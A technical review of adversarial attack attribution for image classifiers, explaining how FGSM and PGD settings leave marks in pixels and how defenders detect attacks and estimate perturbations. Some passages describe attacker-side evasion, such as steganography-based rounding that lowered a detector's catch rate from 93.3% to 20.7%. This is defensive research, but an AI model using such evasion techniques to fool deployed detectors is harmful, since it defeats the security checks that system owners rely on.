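# Inferring an attacker's settings from adversarial images: perturbation radius, step size and step count

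## What are an attack's settings, and what does the defender have to work with?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are photographs. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. The program that makes the copy is called the attack, and whoever runs it chooses its settings: how far a pixel may move, how large each step is, and how many steps to take. Attack attribution means working backwards from the altered picture to the attack and its settings. Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation, believed that the experiments in their 2021 paper, *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, were the first of their kind.

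### A small numerical case

Changes too small to see can have large effects because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using the simplest classifier, a weighted sum. In a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each of the 10,000 pixels has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The file stores 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph of a cat scores +1.0.

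The attacker now darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by two levels, assuming every pixel has room to move that far. Each change lowers the score by 2/255 × 0.02, or about 0.00016. Ten thousand of them lower it by 1.57, so the score falls to −0.57 and the answer becomes "dog". Moving every pixel by two levels in a random direction would typically shift the score by only 0.016, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, with a change of 0.007 per pixel value.

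### The settings and the formulas

The clean image is x, the adversarial image is x′, and the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. To limit δ, an attacker needs a way to measure it, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the usual measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σδᵢ²). In the case above, the ℓ∞ norm is 2/255, about 0.0078, and the ℓ2 norm is √10,000 × 2/255, about 0.78. Changing a single pixel value by 0.78 would give the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm a hundred times larger.

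The perturbation radius ε is the largest perturbation the attacker allows. Interpreting its value requires knowing the norm and the scale of the pixel values. For example, Dotter and colleagues used radii of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2 under ℓ∞ but 1, 2 and 5 under ℓ2, and a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255 on the 0–1 scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

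x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so the attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The two-level change to the cat was an FGSM attack with ε = 2/255.

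Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), for t = 0, 1, …, K − 1

where α is the step size, K is the step count, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed radius. Under ℓ∞ the projection works pixel by pixel. With ε = 8/255 and α = 3/255, a pixel that starts at its clean value and gets the same push each time moves 3 levels, then 6, then tries for 9 and comes back to 8. If the gradient changes sign at the fourth step, the pixel drops to 5. Such histories leave marks on the finished image, which is what gives a defender any hope of reading α and K.

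PGD often starts from a random point inside the allowed radius instead of from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack many times on the same images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss but in quite different places, with angles close to 90° between them. One image and one choice of ε, α and K can therefore produce many different perturbations. A defender cannot identify the settings by looking for a match in a file of known patterns, and has to find something that all those runs have in common.

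Three other attacks matter for what follows, and two of them have no fixed radius at all.

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label flips. Its characteristic setting is the overshoot, a small factor (0.02 in the original experiments) by which it lengthens the final perturbation to carry the image across the boundary.
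- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the squared ℓ2 length of δ plus a penalty that vanishes once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The margin is the confidence κ, and the weight on the penalty is a constant c.
- Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses no gradients. It asks the model for its scores, tries square-shaped changes at random positions, and keeps those that help, with δ staying close to the edge of the allowed radius throughout. The attacker sets ε and the number of tries.

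### Three tasks

Detection means deciding whether someone has attacked an image. Naming the method means identifying the program they used, and estimating the settings means working out the numbers they gave it. Dotter and colleagues assume that detection is finished before attribution begins, as does most later work. But real detectors sometimes flag clean photographs, and a system that can only choose among attacks will name an attack for those too.

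Estimating an attack's settings depends on identifying its method, because different methods have different settings. FGSM has no step count and DeepFool has no radius, so an estimate of either would be meaningless. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) give this dependence as a reason for training one network to predict the method, the settings and the victim model (the model whose gradients or answers the attacker used) together. They also argue for predicting the settings as numbers, using regression, where earlier work had used classification. Classification scores all wrong answers equally, so if the true radius is 10/255, an answer of 20/255 counts as just as wrong as 200/255.

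The literature usually calls these settings "hyperparameters", but the word covers different settings in different papers. Dotter and colleagues apply it to the radius of FGSM, the overshoot of DeepFool, and the confidence and learning rate of C&W. Guo and colleagues vary only the radius of PGD and hold its step size α at 10/255 and its step count K at 100. A good score for "hyperparameter attribution" may therefore be no evidence that a method can infer α or K.

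### Three levels of access

How hard it is to infer an attack's settings depends on what the defender has. The defender has the most to work with when they hold both the clean original and the altered copy, which together give the true δ. Researchers always have both, since they made the attack themselves. Outside the laboratory, a defender might have both if the attacker started from a published photograph. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026), a framework for inferring an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective, assumes the defender has both the observed attacks and the clean inputs.

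A defender who has only the attacked image x′ cannot see δ. The defender must either estimate δ by guessing what the clean image looked like, or train a classifier that takes x′ as input. Both are difficult because δ changes pixel values by only a few levels out of 255, which is small compared with the variation from the photograph's own edges and textures.

The third possibility is the attacked image plus the victim model. A defender who has the model can compute its gradients, rerun candidate attacks and compare the results. Defenders often have the model, because the system under attack is usually theirs, but the attacker may have used a different one. Adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made against one network often fools another, and Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker without access to a model can train a substitute and attack that instead. The gradients used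 to compute δ then come from a network that the defender has never seen.

"From adversarial examples alone" refers to the middle level, where the defender has the attacked image but neither the clean original nor the victim model. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem this way, with the attack instances as the only information available, and includes the radius and step number among the things to infer. This restriction applies only when the defender analyzes an attack. Beforehand, the defender may make any number of attacks with known settings and train on them, and Dotter and colleagues state that they assume knowledge of the possible attacks. The phrase also doesn't specify how many images the defender has, and an attacker may send only one.

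### Why anyone wants the settings

The problem got its name and much of its funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), a solicitation published that July, asked for techniques that automatically recover the "toolchains", the tools and processes, behind attacks on machine learning and behind falsified images, video, audio and text. DARPA planned to pay $1 million per prototype, according to the Information Professionals Association (2020). The first phase was to produce algorithms for identifying toolchains, and the second was to build large databases of toolchains. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) listed longer-term aims, including methods that need little prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, and sort attacks into families without help.

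DARPA gave two reasons for wanting this, better defence and clues to the attacker.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, shows most clearly why a defender would want to know an attacker's settings. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause. The defender has to choose the set of allowed perturbations before training starts, and the protection covers only that set. A model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 carries no guarantee against 16/255. Choi and colleagues argue more generally that many defences assume a fixed attacker and protect poorly when the real one differs, and they report that even an imperfect reconstruction of the attacker helps.

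This reason justifies estimating some settings more than others. Madry and colleagues conjecture that a model robust to PGD will also resist other gradient-based attacks within the same allowed set. If so, a defender who wants to retrain needs the norm and the radius, but has much less use for the attacker's exact step size and step count. The case for estimating those two then rests largely on the other reason.

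### Settings as evidence of identity

DARPA wrote in its RED notice that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary". Dotter and colleagues treat this as part of ordinary cyber attribution, where analysts link intrusions to known groups by their habits and malware, and where a firm attribution can lead to sanctions or prosecution. On this view, an attack's settings are another habit that analysts could use to link it to a group.

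Many people share the same habits, which is a problem for the defender. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) released *Foolbox*, a free toolkit with more than 15 attacks, and CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are also public. Anyone who runs one of these toolkits without changing the defaults leaves the same settings as everyone else who does so. Foolbox adds another difficulty. In the version the paper describes, the user need not choose a radius for FGSM, because the program searches for the smallest step that fools the model. The resulting radius depends on the image and the model rather than on the attacker's preference.

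Supporters reply that an attack's differences from public tools are informative. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, DARPA reasoned that a slightly modified public toolchain points to someone able to modify one, while an attack unlike any known tool may point to high skill and considerable resources. Dotter and colleagues also hope to learn an attacker's sophistication and resources, and they suggest that a recurring combination of method and model could identify a particular adversary.

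This reply is only partly convincing. Many groups are sophisticated, and Dotter and colleagues themselves cite Guitton and Korzak's 2013 argument that sophistication does not necessarily point to a particular actor. Attackers can also choose their settings to mislead, and DARPA expected some toolchains to include tools for hiding the deception. Knowing what carried out an attack is different from knowing who did. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), on attacks by software agents that run on language models, makes the same distinction and tries to identify only what carried out the attack.

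The rarer a setting is, the stronger the evidence it gives about who made an image. Suppose that half of all attackers leave the radius at 8/255, and that a certain group always does. Finding 8/255 in an image doubles the odds that the group made it, which helps little if there are thousands of candidates. Now suppose that another group always uses 11/255, and that only one attacker in 500 does so. Finding 11/255 multiplies the odds for that group by 500. But a rare value helps only if the defender can tell it from the common ones nearby. The early experiments were not designed to test that, since Guo and colleagues spaced their radii 10/255 apart and Dotter and colleagues spaced theirs wider still. Dotter and colleagues concluded from mixed results that hyperparameter attribution "may not be a reliable distinguishing factor" in practice.

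## What marks do the radius, step size and step count leave on the pixels?

FGSM and PGD build a perturbation δ from equal steps, which limits the values δ can take. These values are easiest to describe in whole grey levels, so a radius of 3 here means 3/255. A colour image has three values at each position and the attack changes each one separately, so "pixel" here means one of these values.

### Patterns derived from the update rules

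The following patterns are derivations: they come from the formulas alone, without any experiment.

FGSM with ε = 3 changes almost every pixel by exactly 3, up or down. Pixels where the gradient is zero keep their value, and pixels near 0 or 255 can change by less because values must stay in that range. For example, a pixel at 1 that the attack pushes down stops at 0, and a pixel at 255 that it pushes up does not change.

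PGD can produce more values. Suppose that α = 1 and K = 8, that the attack starts from the clean image, and that the radius is too large to interfere. If m of the K steps push a pixel down, the other K − m push it up, and its total change is

δᵢ = α(K − 2m).

With K = 8 this gives −8, −6, −4 and so on up to 8, all of them even. With K = 9 it gives only odd numbers, from −9 to 9. Neighbouring values lie 2α apart, so a defender who knows δ can read the step size from the gaps, and can tell whether the step count is even or odd. (A zero gradient at one of the steps shifts a pixel onto the wrong set, but that is rare.)

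Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, tried to tell apart step counts of 8, 12 and 16. All three are even, so parity cannot separate them, but the spread of the values might. If every step were independently and equally likely to go up or down, δ would have a standard deviation of α√K, which for α = 1 is 2.8, 3.5 and 4.0 at those three counts. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses the same random-walk assumption to choose step sizes, though it calls the assumption almost certainly false. Real gradients often keep their sign from one step to the next, which widens the spread, and sometimes alternate, which narrows it. The spread also depends on both α and K, so α = 2 with K = 8 and α = 1 with K = 32 both give 5.7. The gaps between values still separate those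 two attacks, since they are 4 levels wide in the first and 2 in the second.

### How clipping, random starts and rounding damage the patterns

Clipping at ε removes the evidence about whether K is even or odd. With α = 1, K = 8 and ε = 4, a pixel pushed up five times and then down three times reaches 4 on the fourth push, stays there on the fifth, and ends at 1. Without the limit, it would have ended at 2. Other pixels hit the limit at other times or never, so the final values can include every whole number from −4 to 4.

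If ε is not a multiple of α, clipping fills in the gaps too. With ε = 8 and α = 3, a pixel clipped at 8 can then step down to 5, 2, −1, −4 and −7. A pixel clipped at −8 can take the same values with the signs reversed. Pixels that were never clipped end at 0 or ±6 after eight steps. The final perturbation can therefore contain every whole number from −8 to 8 except ±3. After nine steps, ±3 can occur, but 0 and ±6 cannot. In principle, a defender with the exact δ could still detect which values are missing, but the evidence would be only a few empty places in a histogram, and a handful of zero gradients would fill them.

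Clipping causes pixel changes to pile up at exactly ε and −ε. When an attack reaches this limit more often, the radius becomes easier to infer, but the step size and step count become harder to infer.

A random start gives every pixel its own offset u, a decimal number between −ε and ε, so the unclipped change becomes u + α(K − 2m). Because u differs from pixel to pixel, the values fill the whole range and the gaps disappear. Clipping then restores part of the pattern, although it damages the pattern in attacks without a random start. When a pixel's change passes the upper limit, clipping sets it to exactly ε, which erases the offset, and the next steps down put it at ε − α, ε − 2α and so on.

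Saving the picture rounds every pixel to a whole number, which can erase all trace of the step size. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) ran PGD for 40 steps, with α = ε/40 from the clean image and 2ε/40 from a random start, so that a pixel starting at one limit could still reach the other. At ε = 8, the smaller step is 0.2 of a grey level. The possible pixel values then lie 0.4 apart, and rounding merges two or three of them into each whole number. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) used 250 steps of ε/100, which are smaller still at ε = 8. Neither attack would leave measurable gaps between pixel values in an ordinary picture file. The step size is easier to recover when it is a whole number of grey levels, as in the work of Goebel and colleagues, who used steps of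 1, 2 and 3.

Rounding also makes the exact radius harder to recover. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, point out that an FGSM image consists of whole numbers only if ε is a whole number. Any ε between 2.5 and 3.5 produces changes of 3 after rounding. An ε between 0.5 and 1 produces changes of 1, and an ε below 0.5 produces none, leaving the clean image. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests 42 image encoders with PGD at ε = 0.375, and rounding would undo all of these attacks because no pixel can change by more than ε.

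Experiments by Bonnet and colleagues confirm that rounding matters in practice. They surveyed 25 papers from 2019 and found that 88% proposed attacks that output an array of decimals rather than a valid image. They then attacked four photographs with PGD and saved the results as PNG files, which rounded the pixel values to integers. None of the files still changed the classification by ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and only one changed the classification by a version hardened with adversarial training.

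An attacker can avoid this failure by choosing whether to round each pixel up or down, and Bonnet and colleagues give a method that uses the gradient to make that choice. Their method again changes the mark the defender sees. FGSM with ε = 3.4 leaves only changes of 3 after ordinary rounding, but a mix of 3s and 4s after their method.

For attacks limited in ℓ2 norm, rounding changes the total length of δ. In the model that Bonnet and colleagues use, rounding a large perturbation adds about n/12 to its squared length, where n is the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 1 on the 0–1 scale, or 255 grey levels, grows to about 279 levels, and a defender would overestimate the radius by 9%. Rounding shortens small perturbations. One of length 0.25, or 64 levels, shrinks to about 19 if the change is spread randomly over the picture,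 because nearly all the individual changes are below half a level and round to zero. Both figures are calculated, not measured, and a real gradient concentrates its changes more than a random direction does.

### Reading the radius when the clean image is available

A defender who has the clean image can subtract it and look for the largest entry of δ. That entry can't exceed ε, and it equals ε if any pixel reaches the limit. With more than a hundred thousand pixels, at least one usually does. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that strong attacks like PGD nearly always use their full budget, and that FGSM has to.

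*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with measurements from attacks on four models that answer questions about pictures, using three sets of questions. The team ran PGD with ε = 8, α = 2 and 15 steps, and stored 120,000 attacked images as 8-bit files. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the largest change in any image was exactly 8 levels. Among the images that changed, the largest change per image averaged between 7.6 and 7.9. Since the changes are whole numbers, well over half of these images must have reached exactly 8. The attack keeps the best image it finds instead of the last one, which may be why some did not reach 8.

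The attack left 6.1% of the images unchanged. The search had found nothing useful for 328 of them, and rounding had erased the change in the other 7,042. A defender who subtracted the clean image from any of these would get zero at every pixel and learn nothing about the settings.

The largest entry also underestimates the radius if the attack never reaches it. PGD with α = 1 and K = 8 changes no pixel by more than 8, whether ε is 8, 16 or 100, so the choice among these radii doesn't affect the pixels. This sometimes happens by accident. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes produced perturbations well short of the intended radius, and it doubles its calculated step sizes as a precaution.

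Even a correct estimate of ε gives only the largest change to any pixel, not how much the others changed. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared FGSM with another one-step attack under the same ℓ∞ limit. The other attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so the most sensitive pixel changes by ε and the rest change less. At the same ε, FGSM lowered the accuracy of a small undefended network by 23 percentage points and the other attack lowered it by 5.5. The largest entry of δ would be the same for both attacks, but a histogram of all the entries would distinguish them.

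### Reading the marks without the clean image

Suppose the defender has only the attacked picture, which includes a patch of sky where every pixel was originally 100. FGSM with ε = 3 turns the patch into a mixture of 97s and 103s. Neighbouring pixels then differ by 0 or 6, so the defender can find the radius by halving the nonzero difference.

PGD with α = 1 and K = 8 leaves even values from 92 to 108 in the same patch, so neighbours differ by even numbers. With K = 9 it leaves odd values from 91 to 109, and the differences are again even. The defender can therefore see the gaps of 2α without the clean image, but can't tell whether K is even or odd without knowing that the sky was originally 100 and not 101.

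Overexposed areas need separate treatment. In a pure white sky, FGSM can only darken pixels, so with a radius of 3 they either drop to 252 or stay at 255. Neighbouring pixels then differ by 0 or 3, and a defender who halved the larger difference as before would infer a radius of 1.5 instead of 3.

Texture hides these marks. Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph of grass may already differ by 30 levels. The attack changes that difference to 24, 30 or 36, all of which are normal for grass. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) quantifies this effect. If a pixel's unpredictable variation has variance σ², a change of ℓ levels has a detectability of ℓ²/σ². A change of 3 levels scores 9 in a sky where σ = 1, and 0.04 in grass where σ = 15. These scores assume that the variation is normally distributed, but they show why a defender can learn more about ε from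 a few smooth regions than from the rest of the picture.

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack whose perturbation is smooth where the original picture is flat and noisy only where the picture already has texture. Neighbouring pixels in a flat region such as the sky then change together, so their differences stay small and halving those differences no longer gives the radius.

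### Three ways to bring out the marks

The picture's content is much stronger than the perturbation, so researchers usually transform the attacked image before analysing it. They have mainly used a high-pass residual, a table of neighbouring pixel pairs, and the difference between the image and a compressed copy.

A high-pass residual removes whatever a pixel's neighbours can predict and keeps the rest. Goebel and colleagues used a Laplacian filter, a 3×3 grid of weights with −8 in the middle and 1 everywhere else. For a pixel X(m, n) it gives

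r(m, n) = (sum of the eight neighbours) − 8 · X(m, n).

The residual r is zero in a flat patch. It is also zero where brightness rises at a steady rate, because the brighter neighbours on one side cancel the darker ones on the other. If FGSM with ε = 3 perturbs the flat patch and j of the eight neighbours move in the opposite direction to the central pixel, r is 6j or −6j, so it is always a multiple of 2ε between −48 and 48. But where a straight edge separates a surface of brightness 100 from one of 180, a pixel beside the edge on the dark side has three bright neighbours, so r is 240 before any attack, five times the largest value the perturbation alone can produce.

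The co-occurrence matrix counts how often each pair of values appears side by side:

C(i, j) = Σₘ,ₙ [X(m, n) = i] · [X(m, n+1) = j],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The flat patch of 100s puts all its counts in the cell (100, 100). After FGSM with ε = 3 they are spread over four cells: (97, 97), (97, 103), (103, 97) and (103, 103). The first and last lie on the diagonal of the table, and the other two lie 6 places off it. A whole photograph contains patches of every brightness, so thousands of such patterns overlap, and the clearest thing left is how far the counts spread from the diagonal.

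Goebel and colleagues built one matrix for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs in each of the three colour channels, and gave all six to a neural network. They also printed the matrices of one photograph before and after PGD, using a large step size and many steps to make the difference easy to see. The spread about the diagonal visibly increased. The matrix discards position, so a network that uses it cannot treat sky differently from grass, as it could with the Laplacian residual. But the matrix keeps the actual brightness values, which the Laplacian discards, so pixels at 0 and 255 remain distinct from the others.

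The compression residual tries to recover δ itself. Nicholson and Emanuele save the attacked image as a JPEG and subtract the result:

δ̂ = x′ − JPEG(x′).

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards much of the fine detail in each, ideally including the perturbation. Subtracting the compressed image from the attacked one then leaves a residual that serves as an estimate of the perturbation δ. Suppose the compression keeps only each block's average. If FGSM has raised 40 pixels of a flat block from 100 to 103 and lowered the other 24 to 97, the average is 100.75, and the residual values are +2.25 and −3.75 instead of +3 and −3, but they are still 6 apart. In general, the residual equals δ plus x − JPEG(x′), the difference between the clean image and the compressed attacked image. In textured regions, this difference includes much of the photograph's own detail.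 Nicholson and Emanuele also tried rebuilding the image from a random sample of its pixels. They trained networks to identify the attack and its radius, and the networks did clearly worse with the JPEG residuals than with the true perturbations.

### Measurements from steganalysis

Steganalysis is the detection of messages hidden in a picture through small changes to its pixels. Its methods also work on adversarial images, and they provide most of the measured evidence that the marks exist in real photographs.

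*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested two standard sets of features on photographs from ImageNet. The smaller set, SPAM, has 686 features. It takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and records how likely each difference is given the two before it. The larger set, SRM, has 34,671 features. It computes residuals with 45 predictors and counts how often groups of four neighbouring residuals occur together. Liu and colleagues trained detectors on attacks by FGSM and by its iterative version, with α = 1 and clipping at ε. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors caught.

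| Attack | Features | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | SPAM | 94.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| FGSM | SRM | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | SPAM | 94.1 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | SRM | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

Detection improves with the radius in every row, as the derivations predict, and at each radius the iterative attack is a little harder to catch than FGSM. The two attacks without a fixed radius are even harder to catch, with SPAM detecting 85% of DeepFool images and 68% of C&W images.

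These results concern detection, and features that detect attacks well can be poor at measuring ε. SPAM uses only differences between −3 and 3. In an exactly flat patch, FGSM produces differences of 4 levels at ε = 2 and 16 levels at ε = 8, both outside that range. The features would reflect the loss of many of the usual small differences, but they would look much the same for either radius.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues used a much simpler method on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They predicted each pixel from its eight neighbours, averaged the prediction errors with less weight on textured areas, and called an image adversarial if its average exceeded the highest average among 50,000 clean digits. Against PGD images made to fool an ordinary network, the method caught none at ε = 13, 53% at about 26 and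 all at 51. Those radii are far larger than those used on photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works at small ones.

Schöttle and colleagues repeated the test with PGD images made against an adversarially trained network. At ε = 77, the method caught every image made against the ordinary network but only 4.7% of those made against the adversarially trained one. They report that first tests suggested attacks on the trained network change more pixels in a uniform way, so each pixel stays closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. The same attack with the same radius can evidently leave a strong or weak mark, depending on the model it targets. A defender who estimated ε from the strength of the residual would therefore confuse the effect of the radius with that of the model.

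Unlike these two studies, Bonnet and colleagues tested attacks that produce valid 8-bit images. They used ImageNet photographs and attacks that kept the distortion as small as possible. They trained their detectors only on FGSM images and allowed false alarms on 5% of clean images. With SRM features, they caught 72% of FGSM images and 65% of PGD images. They report that they could not reproduce the better results of Liu and colleagues, and suggest that finer attacks or the rounding may explain the gap. SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, caught 93.5% of FGSM images and 93.3% of PGD images.

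The PGD perturbations in that experiment had an average ℓ2 norm of 84 grey levels, the same as if about one pixel value in 21 had changed by a single level. So the marks of an attack can survive rounding even when most of the picture is untouched. The FGSM perturbations' ℓ2 norm was more than three times as large, but SRNet detected them at nearly the same rate, so how easily a detector catches an image is a poor guide to the size of the perturbation.

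Bonnet and colleagues then tried to make attacks harder to detect by replacing the rounding step with one borrowed from steganography. The new step places the final whole-number changes on pixels where they are hard to detect, and tends to move neighbouring pixels and colour channels in the same direction. SRNet's detection rate for PGD fell from 93.3% to 20.7%, even though the average length of the perturbation rose from 84 to 232. They did not retrain SRNet on the new images, so the marks may have changed into a form absent from its training data, and a detector trained on such images might catch more of them.

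## Can the defender recover the perturbation and name the attack method?

To infer an attack's settings, a defender usually estimates the perturbation δ from the attacked photograph x′, then gives the estimate to a classifier. A good estimate excludes the photograph's own content, which would otherwise hide the marks of the attack.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, measured how much knowing the true perturbation δ helps a network name the attack. They used five methods to attack images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained a network to name the method or answer "clean". From the image alone the network was right 57.5% of the time, where random guessing among the six answers would score 16.7%. When they also gave it the true δ, it was right 94.2% of the time. Part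 of that gain came from clean images, which are easy to identify because their δ is zero everywhere. But accuracy also rose for all five attacks, for example from 56.2% to 99.9% for DeepFool.

In practice, the defender has to estimate δ, usually by restoring the clean image as x̂ and subtracting it from the adversarial image x′, which gives δ̂ = x′ − x̂. As with the JPEG residual of Nicholson and Emanuele, every error in the restored image carries over in full to the estimate. An error of three grey levels is hard to see in a photograph, but it is as large as the entire change FGSM makes to a pixel at ε = 3/255. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by training the restorer.

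### Denoising with a classifier's predictions in the loss

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from an attacked one. Their training data were 37,500 ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM, PGD and C&W against five classifiers. The perturbation radii ranged from 1/255 to almost 20/255 for FGSM and almost 40/255 for PGD.

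The obvious way to train D, minimising the average absolute difference between D(x′) and x (the pixel error), can leave the attack working even when that error is small. In the earlier cat example, the attack changed every pixel by two levels and lowered the score from +1.0 to −0.57. A denoiser that undoes a quarter of each change leaves an error of 1.5 levels per pixel and a score of −0.18, so the classifier still answers "dog". Another denoiser might remove the attack completely but add a random error of two levels per pixel. Its pixel error is larger, but the score stays close to +1.0 because random errors mostly cancel out.

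Gong and colleagues therefore added two requirements on the predictions of a fixed classifier f̂, for which they used a network called VGG19. They write x̂ = D(x′) for the restored image and x̂′ = x + (x′ − x̂) for the true clean image with the estimated perturbation added to it. In this notation, the loss is

E‖D(t(x′)) − t(x)‖₁ + λ · E[CE(f̂(x̂), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x̂′), f̂(x′))].

E averages over the training pairs and over transformations t of the images, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute pixel differences. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as two sets of predictions differ more, and λ is a weight set to 0.025. One cross-entropy term penalises a restored image that f̂ classifies differently from the clean original. The other penalises an estimated perturbation that does not reproduce the attack's effect on the clean image.

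The transformations are cropping with padding, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Both move pixels without altering the perturbation in them, whereas a transformation such as blurring would damage it. Gong and colleagues also apply transformations in the two prediction terms, but only those that leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

They compared their method with a plain denoiser and with denoised smoothing, an existing defence that requires correct predictions only for the restored image. The pixel error in the table is the average ℓ2 distance between x̂ and x, and therefore also between δ̂ and δ.

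| Measure | Plain denoiser | Denoised smoothing | Gong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Restored image gets the clean image's label | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked label | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

The plain denoiser has the smallest pixel error and the worst predictions, as the cat example suggests. Its poor predictions matter less to someone who wants the attack's settings, because the radius and step size show in the pixel values of δ. The added prediction terms made the estimate of those values worse. When Gong and colleagues kept the transformations but set λ to zero, the pixel error fell to 8.92, lower than the plain denoiser's.

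All of these errors are large compared with the traces that the settings leave. In a test on PGD images, the true perturbations had an average length of 20.60, and the full method's error was 11.73, or 57% of that. On a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 11.73 would be about 7.7 grey levels per pixel value, which would hide the gaps between values that a step size of 1 or 2 levels leaves.

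Gong and colleagues also tried to undo attacks by running PGD from the attacked image back towards the correct class. They gave PGD the true class, the victim model and the radius, yet its error was between 22.67 and 27.63, higher than the 20.60 a defender would get by using the attacked image itself as the estimate of the clean one. Many perturbations restore the label, so the one PGD finds need not be the attacker's.

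They did not infer any numerical setting. They varied PGD's step size between 4/255 and 6/255, with and without a random start, and the pixel error stayed between 8.91 and 8.97. The denoiser therefore works about equally well on all four versions, but the test doesn't show whether anyone could tell the versions apart.

Gong and colleagues name an attack by comparing it with a library of known ones. The defender restores the clean image, attacks it with every method in the library, and runs the denoiser on each result to estimate its perturbation. The best match is the method whose estimated perturbation is closest in direction to that of the new attack. They illustrate this with a single example, in which a PGD attack on the network AlexNet matched a PGD attack on VGG19, and report no accuracy. A library could include the same method with different settings, but they did not try that.

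### Training the restorer and the attack classifier together

Souri and colleagues' system, REDRL ("Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning"), uses a network G to restore the clean image, then subtracts the result from the attacked image x′ to get the residual r = x′ − G(x′). A second network takes r and x′ as input and classifies the attack. G has no shortcut connection from its input to its output, because that would let the perturbation pass directly into the restored image.

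Souri and colleagues train both networks at once on

L = L_attack + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.1 · L_feature + L_label.

L_pixel measures the absolute pixel difference between the restored and clean images. L_feature compares the features that a network trained on ImageNet computes for the two images, and L_label penalises a restored image that an ordinary classifier labels differently from the clean one. L_attack penalises naming the wrong attack. It affects both G and the second network, so training rewards any residual that makes attacks easier to distinguish, whether or not it resembles δ.

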